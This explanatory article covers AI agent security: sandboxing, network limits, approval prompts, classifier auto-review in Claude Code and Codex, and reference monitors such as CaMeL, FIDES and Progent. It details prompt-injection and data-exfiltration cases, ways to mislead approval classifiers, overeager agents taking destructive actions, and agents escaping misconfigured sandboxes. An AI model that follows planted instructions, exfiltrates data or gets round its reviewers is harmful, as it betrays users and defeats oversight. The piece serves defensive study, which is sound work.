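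Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers without customers having to do anything. Kale writes that the patch closed one route for taking data out but didn't fix the underlying confused deputy problem. A company that builds a similar agent can itself limit the damage. An agent that processes a form needs the submission, and perhaps one customer's record, but not the whole customer list. If it must send email, the mail service can restrict it to a fixed internal address.

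Capsule found much the same problem in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a public sales enquiry form that accepted any text. A single submission could extract many customers' records because the tool that looked up enquiries could return records in bulk.

Salesforce called the route by which the data left "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional setting that requires a person to approve the email. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. A tool that returned only the enquiry under review would have prevented the bulk theft with or without that approval.

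### What isolation blocks and what it misses

Credentials limit what an agent can do at services that check them. They don't restrict which files the agent opens on the same machine or where it sends data it was allowed to read, so the runtime has to set those limits. OpenAI's guide warns that a harness doesn't provide isolation by itself, and may run a shell command with all the access of the machine it is on.

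| Limit | What it blocks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Reading stored passwords, changing settings, deleting documents outside the working folder | Secrets and valuable files inside the working folder, and data the agent reaches through a connected service |
| Processes | Starting unapproved programs, using administrator rights, interfering with other programs, exhausting the machine | Anything harmful that an approved program can do |
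| Network | Sending data to unapproved addresses, downloading an attacker's code, taking orders from an attacker's server | Leaks through approved addresses, and damage to local files |

The operating system or the container has to enforce these limits. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts them with controls in the model and harness, which fail in ways that are hard to predict. In the Forum's example, a prompt injection does little in a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow tools, but steals data or changes the system when the agent can access the whole file system and stored credentials.

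Isolation often doesn't cover connected tools. If a sandbox covers only the shell, as in Codex, a local MCP server can still use any files and network access available to the account it runs under. A remote service is outside the sandbox altogether, so even an agent in an empty container can delete all the mail in a mailbox if it has a tool for deleting mail.

Some products also isolate an agent from its user's accounts. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "logged out" mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials. In this mode the agent can compare prices or read the news, but it can't book anything through the user's account.

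In 2026, test agents at several AI laboratories reached real systems through misconfigured isolation, so an owner has to verify that a sandbox works, not just that it is switched on. This is harder when a provider runs the agent. OpenAI's guide says the provider is then often responsible for isolation and the customer for what the agent may access. It advises customers to find out what evidence the provider can offer for the controls they can't see.

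### Why outbound access matters most

Limiting which files an agent can read protects secrets only if the owner knows where they all are, and few people could list every password on their laptop. Limiting network access can help protect the forgotten ones, because if the agent reads a password but can't send anything to an outsider, the password stays on the machine.

Unrestricted outbound access also undermines other controls. A company might require approval for every message the agent sends through its email tool, but an agent with a shell and an open network connection can send the same data without it. OpenAI gives a shell and unrestricted outbound traffic as an example of two capabilities that a company should test together.

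An agent can rarely run without a network connection. When the harness runs on the user's machine and the model runs at a provider, the harness has to send the provider the prompt, including the files the agent has read. But the shell and other tools don't need to share that connection. The owner can let the harness reach the model provider and block everything else by default, then allow the addresses the work requires. A coding agent may need a package registry, while an agent that edits local documents may need no additional addresses.

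#### When an approved destination leaks

Adding an address to the list means trusting whatever the service there does with the data it receives. *SearchLeak* (2026), from Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, shows how this can fail. A link to a real Microsoft site could carry instructions to Microsoft 365 Copilot, and a single click by the user would make Copilot search the user's mail and files on the attacker's behalf.

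The attacker then had to get the stolen data out. IT-Administrator's *Copilot verriet alles per Linkklick* explains that the page could load images only from approved domains, which included Microsoft's search engine Bing. But Bing's image search would fetch an image from an outside address. The browser contacted Bing, which passed the request, with the data inside it, to the attacker's server. The attack also relied on a flaw that let the page display Copilot's answer before cleaning it. Dolev Taler of Varonis says that each weakness would have been manageable alone. Microsoft has fixed the chain, which it tracked as CVE-2026-42824 and rated critical.

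An agent can also leak data through its user's own inbox. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email their own user without approval, presumably because a message to oneself seems harmless. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes how such a message could include images stored on an outside server. When the user opened the message, the mail program requested the images and sent the attacker whatever the agent had put in the image addresses, which could include download links that worked without a login. Restricting the runtime's network access wouldn't have blocked the request, because it came from the user's mail program.

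Before approving a destination, an owner should find out a few things about it:

- whether an outsider can read anything the agent writes there, as the customer could with the support ticket;
- whether the service will fetch or forward things to an address the agent supplies, as Bing did;
- whether another program will later display the agent's output and load content from outside, as the mail program did.

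An owner who can't rule these out can still restrict what the agent does at the destination, for example by letting it download packages from a registry but not publish them. A network filter that checks only the address can't distinguish downloading from publishing, so the owner may need a credential without publishing rights or a proxy that inspects the requests.

Some developers restrict web browsing without a fixed list, according to the Frontier Model Forum. They prevent their agents from automatically opening any address that isn't already in a public index. An address composed from a user's private data almost certainly isn't in such an index. An agent could still leak a little information through its choice of which public page to open, but stealing a customer database this way would be slow.

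### What the limits cost

These controls mainly inconvenience the people who use the agent. A build fails when the package registry it needs is blocked, and a user whose agent has a credential for one repository has to request more access when the bug turns out to be in another. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push staff towards tools with less oversight. It recommends telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. Without that information, the easiest way to get past an unexplained failure is to turn off the sandbox.

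Limits are most worthwhile when they barely interfere with the agent's work. The developer who wanted a list of tickets didn't need credentials for every table, and a form-processing agent that reports to one internal address can still do its job if it can't email anyone else. Limits like these only take the time needed to set up a second account or a short list of allowed addresses. But an agent meant to research freely on the web with private files at hand can't do its job under a network limit, so its owner would do better to split the work between sessions.

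### Standards and official guidance

Companies can already build most of this from existing standards, but there is no settled way to combine them for agents. The *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, run by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is meant to encourage industry-led technical standards and open protocols so that agents can work securely on behalf of users and across different systems. The Center had already asked for public comments on agent security in January, in the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, gives an overview of the replies. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Center also planned sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors to inform later standards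 and possible guidance.

The document by Booth and colleagues is the closest of these to the problem of credentials. It is a concept paper from February 2026, with a comment period that ran until 2 April, for a proposed project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. The standards under consideration include:

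- OAuth, for giving an agent limited access, and OpenID Connect, which adds verified identity to it;
- SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities;
- SCIM, for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems;
- Next Generation Access Control, which can base decisions on attributes of the user and the resource and change its policy in response to events.

The project would also look at tracking the sources of an agent's prompts and data so that access decisions can take them into account. At first it would cover only agents inside companies, and not external agents from untrusted sources, such as a customer's shopping agent, because a company has more control over its own agents and the systems they use.

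"AI Agent Authentication and Authorization", by Pieter Kasselman and others, is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. OpenAI cites the draft's third revision and describes it as an individual draft and a work in progress, not an IETF standard. Kale mentions another IETF draft, on how agents could share authorisation information when they work across organisations. Such drafts can change or lapse, so a buyer shouldn't treat a vendor's claim to follow one as a certification.

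None of these NIST documents or IETF drafts is binding on companies, but the questions they raise are still useful to someone choosing a product. Booth and colleagues ask, for instance, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how its logs can link that action to a human authorisation. A vendor that can't answer either question is probably selling an agent that uses a borrowed login or a shared account.

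## Human approval and automatic permission modes

Even an agent with narrow credentials and a tight sandbox will sometimes have a good reason to exceed its limits, such as downloading a package from an address that isn't on its allowlist. Someone or something then has to decide whether to let it. Coding agents offer four ways to make that decision.

- Ask before every action. The harness shows the user each command or edit and waits for an answer.
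- Ask once. The user trusts a whole folder at the start of a session, or writes a rule that allows a type of command, and the harness doesn't ask again about anything the answer covers.
- Let a classifier decide. A second model call reviews actions and approves those it judges safe. Anthropic calls this auto mode in Claude Code, and OpenAI calls it Auto-review in Codex.
- Never ask. Claude Code's bypass mode and Codex's Full Access mode run everything.

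The third option is becoming the usual one. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on three of its paid plans on 14 August 2026. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published that August, reports 97%. Most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would accept them too, so these rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. People may find a plan easier to judge than a shell command that follows dozens of others.

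An experiment in the August report provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these requests. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

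The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to change the default. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue. These results are a bad sign for any design that relies on frequent approvals, including an agent that has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two and depends on human supervision.

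Adding one of these testers as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%, because the testers refused six of the 116 that auto mode let through.

Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts a Python or JavaScript interpreter, which is nearly the same as allowing every command, because an interpreter can run any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

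*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports similar habits inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file permanently approved a command that starts a second Codex without restrictions. Frequent prompts can therefore leave a machine less protected than occasional ones, because they lead people to switch the prompts off.

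### How automatic review works

In auto mode, Claude Code runs some actions without classifier review. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately. Edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later through version control, also run immediately. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the folder. Auto mode also suspends the user's broad rules allowing interpreters, which would otherwise let commands skip the review.

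The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes tool results so that text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate filter checks tool results for planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

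The review has up to two stages. The first is a quick yes or no, tuned to block too much. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons at length about the same information and may allow it. In Anthropic's March tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But the full process also missed more dangerous actions. Of 52 that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions while trying to be helpful, it missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

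In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger. For instance, it detected that a command would overwrite a project's history, but treated the user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission. Overeager agents make the same mistake when they misjudge how much a request covers, so a second model doesn't necessarily correct the first.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

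Codex relies more on its sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes only who decides on exceptions and leaves the sandbox's limits as they were.

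Both companies have published miss rates.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Reviewer | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 prompts swapped into testers' sessions | The testers | 86.4% |
| The same 1,053 | Claude Code auto mode | 11% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Claude Code auto mode | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Claude Code auto mode | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | Claude Code auto mode | 7% |
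| Synthetic overeager actions | Codex Auto-review | 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injections that run code, steal secrets or upload data | Codex Auto-review | 0.7% |

These figures can't be used to rank the two products, because each company tested on its own cases, and the choice of cases can change the results a lot. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering to the last test, Auto-review's miss rate rose from 0.7% to 9.8%, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the extra cases weren't serious enough to block.

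Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both auto mode and Codex's Auto-review on 72 scenarios with planted instructions, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. But the Claude models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% in bypass mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The effect of automatic review is clearer in Codex, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded with Full Access. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which may perform differently.

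Evidence from ordinary use also favours auto mode, though less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 scenarios about running software systems. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so 81% isn't an everyday miss rate. But many of the risky changes were file edits that the classifier never reviewed. The exemption for project files is therefore a weakness, because editing a file that controls a live system isn't routine coding.

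In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permissions, but arguably a step back for those who check every action carefully. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### A folder prompt that also starts programs

A careful person can still approve something harmful if the prompt leaves out important information. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, describes this problem in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. When a user opens a project, each tool asks whether to trust the folder. If the user agrees, the tool can start any MCP servers listed in the project, and they run as ordinary programs on the user's machine. A malicious project can include settings that approve its own servers. These servers run outside any sandbox, can read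 files anywhere in the user's account, and start before the model has done anything.

All four prompts default to "yes", so pressing Enter accepts them. Gemini CLI lists the MCP servers by name, and Cursor CLI warns about MCP without listing the servers. Claude Code and Copilot CLI only ask whether to trust the folder. An older version of Claude Code's prompt warned that MCP servers could run code. It also let the user trust the folder with the servers switched off. Version 2.1 removed both the warning and this option.

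A build server, which automatically tests and packages code, shows no approval prompt because nobody is at a terminal. Anthropic's official GitHub component also turns on a project's MCP servers automatically. If the build server runs Claude Code on an outsider's pull request, the outsider can start a program that reads the build server's credentials.

The user trusts the code in the folder, but the tools treat this as permission for the folder's author to start programs with the user's full rights. Adversa AI recommends that tools ignore any approval stored inside the project and show a separate prompt that lists each server and defaults to "no". Claude Code is already stricter about a related setting. If a project tries to turn on bypass mode, Claude Code shows a red warning that defaults to exiting. Anthropic told Adversa AI that the two settings work on different surfaces, and that the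 extra warning for bypass mode doesn't mean the other setting lacks a necessary boundary.

Companies can protect themselves without waiting for a new prompt. In Claude Code, they can switch off project-defined servers through centrally managed settings, which a project can't override. However, Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI says in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that he hasn't often seen companies use such settings securely. On build servers, companies can run the agent only on code that someone has reviewed and keep production credentials off the machine.

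### A prompt that names the wrong file

In the GhostApproval flaw, the approval prompt shows the name of a symbolic link, but the edit changes the file the link points to. Wiz's *GhostApproval* (July 2026) explains how a malicious project can use this to get an agent to change a file that controls who can log in to the machine or what runs when the user opens a terminal. In one test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning correctly identified the target as a shell configuration file, but the prompt named only a project settings file.

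In two of the six assistants, the approval buttons appeared only after the agent had changed the file, and a third showed no prompt. The table gives the vendors' responses when Wiz published its findings on 8 July.

| Assistant | What the user saw | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the edit | Fixed in May |
| Google Antigravity | The link's name | Fixed in May |
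| Cursor | The link's name | Fixed in June |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the edit | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |
| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |
| Claude Code | The link's name | Rejected the report, but current versions warn the user |

The users relied on the prompt to identify the file, but the assistants used the path the project supplied without checking it. Wiz recommends that assistants find the real target before asking for approval, warn if it is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees. According to The Hacker News, Adversa AI had independently found the same pattern in May in six coding agents, including GitHub Copilot and Grok Build. This suggests a shared design weakness.

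### Whether the user made the decision

Anthropic told Wiz that the case was outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. In its view, the user had chosen to trust the folder at the start of the session and then to approve the edit. It similarly told Adversa AI that a user who trusts a folder when prompted consents to the folder's whole configuration.

This position has some merit. A developer who runs a malicious project's installer by hand can lose just as much as one whose agent runs it. A vendor couldn't keep a promise to take responsibility for everything a trusted project does, so it has to set a limit somewhere.

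Wiz replies that informed consent requires accurate information. If the prompt names one file and the edit changes another, the consent is "formally present but substantively empty". Wiz doesn't claim to settle how far a tool should protect people from deceptive projects, but it points out that Amazon, Google and Cursor all treated the flaw as a vulnerability. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may set its own boundary and objects only to how little the prompt discloses.

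Wiz has the better argument about the second decision, because approving an edit to one file isn't approving an edit to another. The first decision is harder to judge. Trusting a project clearly involves some risk, but Claude Code's prompt mentions reading, editing and executing files "here", while an MCP server can read the whole account. Whoever is to blame afterwards, it makes sense to put the check in the harness, because the harness can easily look up a link's target and the user can't see it in the prompt.

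Claude Code now has such a check. Anthropic told Wiz that it released the warning on 5 February in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report, as part of its own security work. But Wiz lists a later release, version 2.1.42, as affected, and neither company has explained the discrepancy.

### A harmless command with a hidden effect

An approval prompt can show the exact command an agent will run without revealing what the command will do. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), Mozilla's 0DIN security programme demonstrated this with Claude Code. A developer asks the agent to get a new project running. The project reports an ordinary error and suggests a setup command, which the agent runs. The command retrieves a value from a record on the internet and executes it, which gives the attacker control of the developer's account.

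The harmful code isn't in any of the project's files, so neither a human reviewer nor a scanner would find it there. The attacker can also change the value at any time without touching the project. The agent treated an error message as trustworthy advice, and the setup script accepted whatever the outside record contained.

Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will run, including any scripts it starts and anything those scripts fetch. The harness would also have to run exactly the content it showed. Otherwise the attacker could supply harmless content for the preview and different content when the command runs, much as code in the plugin repositories could change after a marketplace had reviewed it. Blocking the connection avoids this problem, provided the project can be set up without it.

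### Persuading the reviewer

Automatic review doesn't depend on a tired human, but an attacker can target the classifier instead. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* demonstrated this by giving coding agents an ordinary request to test the security of a third-party software library. The researchers had added a hostile program to the library, along with documentation that presented it as part of the project's security checks and source code that made it look legitimate. Claude Code in auto mode and Codex with Auto-review both ran the program without asking the user.

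The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and with GPT-5.5 in Codex. The researchers designed it for Sonnet 4.6 and used it unchanged on the others. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noted that the added files didn't belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noted that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway.

Auto mode's standard rules are meant to block code from outside repositories that the agent has no reason to trust. But the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Here it would have received a request for security testing followed by a command to run a security checker, which looks like what the user asked for. The tool results contained information that might have shown the program was unsafe, but the harness removes them to keep planted text away from the classifier.

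The researchers repeated the attack successfully "numerous times" but published no success rate, so it isn't clear how often it would work. Still, the attack worked on Sonnet 5 in a slightly earlier version of Claude Code, whereas the model resisted all of Trajectory Labs' attacks in auto mode. Trajectory Labs had optimised those attacks against an older model. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

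The AI Now Institute concludes that no agent that can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems should read untrusted data, even for defensive work. It doesn't consider human approval a good substitute, because people tire and many wouldn't recognise the signs of an attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI disagrees with the wider conclusion. He thinks the demonstration discredits a common set-up in which one process combines untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment, protected only by a classifier. He recommends separating these three elements and adding stronger runtime controls.

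His remedy suits this case well. An agent can review a library's source code without running it. If the review requires running the code, the agent can use a disposable container with no credentials or network connection. Sandboxes have flaws too, as the AI Now Institute points out, but the attacker would need a second exploit to reach anything valuable.

### What an approval request should show

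An approver needs to know what an action will do, but the text of a command often doesn't show it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command for clearing old build files and recompiling a program. Each project defines the command for itself, so the same text deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another.

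The Caper system runs each command first in an isolated container with the network switched off, after saving a copy of the container's state. It records which files the command changes, which protected files it reads and which outside addresses it tries to reach. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

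Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. On 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, Caper allowed a harmful outcome in 6.7%, compared with 14.8% for the best of the other systems. On 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool that the command started, Caper allowed a harmful outcome in 7.8%, compared with 35.3% for the best of the others. Each of these 102 tasks had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions.

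The second benchmark favours a system that observes effects, and Wu and colleagues built it themselves. They also ran each task only once. But Caper more than halved the rate of harm on the first benchmark as well. Its main limitation is that it can undo only what happens inside the container. It couldn't have tried out PocketOS's deletion first, because the hosting company would have carried it out immediately. With a command like Mozilla's, the report would show an attempted connection but not what the server would have sent.

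The same information would help a human approver. The questions on the right below take longer to read, but a person can answer them sensibly.

| What the request should show | A request that hides it | A request that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| The resolved target | Edit the project's settings? | Edit your shell's start-up file, which is outside this project? |
| The effect | Trust this folder? | Start two programs that can read every file in your account? |
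| The destination | Share the report? | Publish the report on a site that anyone can read? |
| Whether it can be undone | Delete this volume? | Delete the production database and its backups, with no delay for recovery? |

The harness should get these facts from the file system and the service involved, not from the agent's description of its plan, because a hijacked agent could describe a theft as a backup. When the harness can't determine the effect, the request should include a note that the effect is unknown. The request also has to reach someone with authority over whatever is at risk, unlike Ash's request to reset its owner's email.

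### When to use a hard limit instead

Improving an approval prompt doesn't help when nobody is there to answer it. On a build server or in an overnight job, any action that would need approval should fail unless the owner has allowed it in advance. Prompts are also unnecessary for actions the task never needs, because the owner can withhold permission for them.

Severe and irreversible actions need a hard limit even if the reviewer is fairly good. Suppose a reviewer blocks 89% of dangerous commands, as auto mode did in Anthropic's experiment, and an agent attempts ten of them. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one command gets through is about 69%. That reviewer is helpful when the damage is a deleted draft, but it isn't enough to protect the only copy of a customer database.

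Anthropic has added what it calls hard denies, which are actions the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This prevents the classifier from treating a vague request as consent, but it still has to identify the action as theft. A network rule that blocks the destination stops the transfer even if the classifier misses it.

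Human approval remains useful for rare decisions that depend on what the owner wants. No fixed rule can determine, for example, whether a firm still needs its document-signing subscription. A manager who gets one such request a month, with the price and contract length included, can probably give it proper attention.

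## Enforcing permissions outside the model

A manager can consider one unusual contract a month, but the thousands of ordinary actions in between also need checking. A program outside the model, which security engineers call a reference monitor, can check them. It compares each action with a policy before the action takes effect and refuses anything the policy doesn't allow, however persuasive the planted text was. Narisetty and colleagues credit the idea to Anderson and list three requirements.

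- Always invoked: every action has to pass through the monitor. Codex's sandbox doesn't meet this requirement for an agent with MCP tools, because it covers only the shell.
- Tamper-proof: the agent can't change the monitor or its policy. GitHub Copilot failed here when planted text could make it turn off its own approval requests.
- Small enough to verify: people can check that the monitor does what it should. A classifier built on a language model can't meet this requirement, because nobody can work out in advance how it will treat every input.

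A monitor can meet all three requirements and still allow a request it should refuse if it has no information about who influenced that request, as happened with the operating system in Hardy's story. Designs for AI agents differ mainly in what information they give the monitor.

### One task for every design

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives an example that suits all of these designs. Ava asks an agent to read a report by Ben and update a customer's record to show whether the customer's problem has been fixed. The agent can't ignore the report, because only the report contains that information.

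Suppose the agent also has a tool that deletes records. The report could contain a planted instruction to delete the record, which Ava never asked for. It could also give a false status, which the agent would enter while doing exactly what Ava asked.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's output under a name and gives the privileged model only the name.

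For Ava's task, the privileged model plans three steps: fetch the report, have the quarantined model extract the status, and write that status to the customer's record. The planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot delete anything.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, develops this pattern into a working system. According to TechSpot, the privileged model writes its plan in a stripped-down version of Python, and a secure interpreter runs the plan while tracking where each value came from. Before a sensitive action, the interpreter can check the values involved against a policy and refuse the action or ask the user to approve it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen alarmingly little progress in two and a half years until CaMeL finally broke the trend.

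CaMeL sets the plan before the agent reads the report, but the status still comes from the report. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on the same gap in a simulated smart home. The owner asked CaMeL to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. Text planted in the message substituted another person's ID, and that person got access even though the plan was correct and didn't change. The interpreter could have prevented this only with a policy on where such an ID may come from. Likewise, a false status reaches Ava's customer record unless someone has written a policy that covers it.

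Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. It also includes planted instructions that pursue 36 attack goals. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so running the model would cost nearly three times as much. A developer also has to rebuild the agent around CaMeL's interpreter.

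### Labelling data and tracking its flow

A monitor can also attach labels to data and follow them as the agent works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES at Microsoft that uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, or lists everyone who may have written it. A confidentiality label marks data as public or secret, or lists everyone who may read it. If $R$ is the set of permitted readers and $W$ the set of possible writers, then data derived from both $x$ and $y$ has the labels

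$$R(x) \cap R(y) \quad\text{and}\quad W(x) \cup W(y).$$

Suppose Ava, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another. Only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If the same lists describe who can write to each document, any of the four could have contributed to the summary.

The simplest monitor of this kind gives the whole prompt one label. Once the model has read Ben's report, the monitor labels the prompt untrusted and refuses any consequential action. This stops the planted deletion but also Ava's update. FIDES avoids the problem by hiding untrusted data from the planning model for as long as possible.

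1. The planning model asks for the report. The harness labels the text untrusted, stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks an isolated model to read the variable and choose "open", "in progress" or "resolved". The software that generates the isolated model's answer prevents it from producing anything else.
3. The harness stores the answer in another variable. Its label records that the answer is untrusted and can have only three values.
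4. The planning model requests the update and gives the second variable as the status. The monitor finds that the request and the customer's ID come from trusted text and that only the status is untrusted. The policy can accept this, because a choice among three words has no room for an instruction.

According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the advantage of the dual-LLM pattern for labelling is that the planner's context stays free of untrusted text, which allows more flexible rules. But Ben can still get a false status into the record. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that text can manipulate the isolated model, for example into producing an empty summary. A stricter policy could require every argument to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't do Ava's task.

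In the AgentDojo tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company can't know which fields future attacks will use. The result is good evidence that FIDES enforces correct labels, but not that people will label their data correctly.

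The policies also stopped the agent from completing many ordinary tasks. The table shows the percentage completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84 |
| One label for the whole prompt | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 42 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50 |

Some of these failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy exists to prevent. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names or made an unnecessary call. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so some of these failures will probably become less common as models improve.

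### Rules for each tool call

Progent leaves the agent's design alone and checks its tool calls. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a policy as a list of rules about tools and their arguments. For Ava's task, it could have two rules:

- the agent may read Ben's report;
- the agent may change this customer's status to "open", "in progress" or "resolved".

When the agent requests a tool call, the monitor first checks for a rule that forbids it and then for one that allows it. If it finds neither, it blocks the call. The planted instruction may lead the model to request a deletion, but no rule allows one, so the monitor returns an error and the agent can carry on with the update.

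Writing such a list by hand for every request would be impractical, so Progent has a model write it from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. But some requests don't reveal which calls the task will need, such as when Ava asks the agent to do whatever Ben's report recommends. The same model can therefore propose a new list after each tool result, though by then it may have read planted text.

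Progent handles this with a solver, a program that can determine whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

The new policy $P'$ needs approval if it would allow any call that the current policy $P$ does not, so the agent's permissions cannot grow without approval. Planted text might lead the policy-writing model to add a rule that allows deleting records, but the solver would identify that rule as an expansion.

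On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% is therefore mainly evidence that GPT-4o wrote good policies. It barely tests the solver's guarantee, which has no force if every request is approved. The rate on AgentDojo was 2.5% when the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

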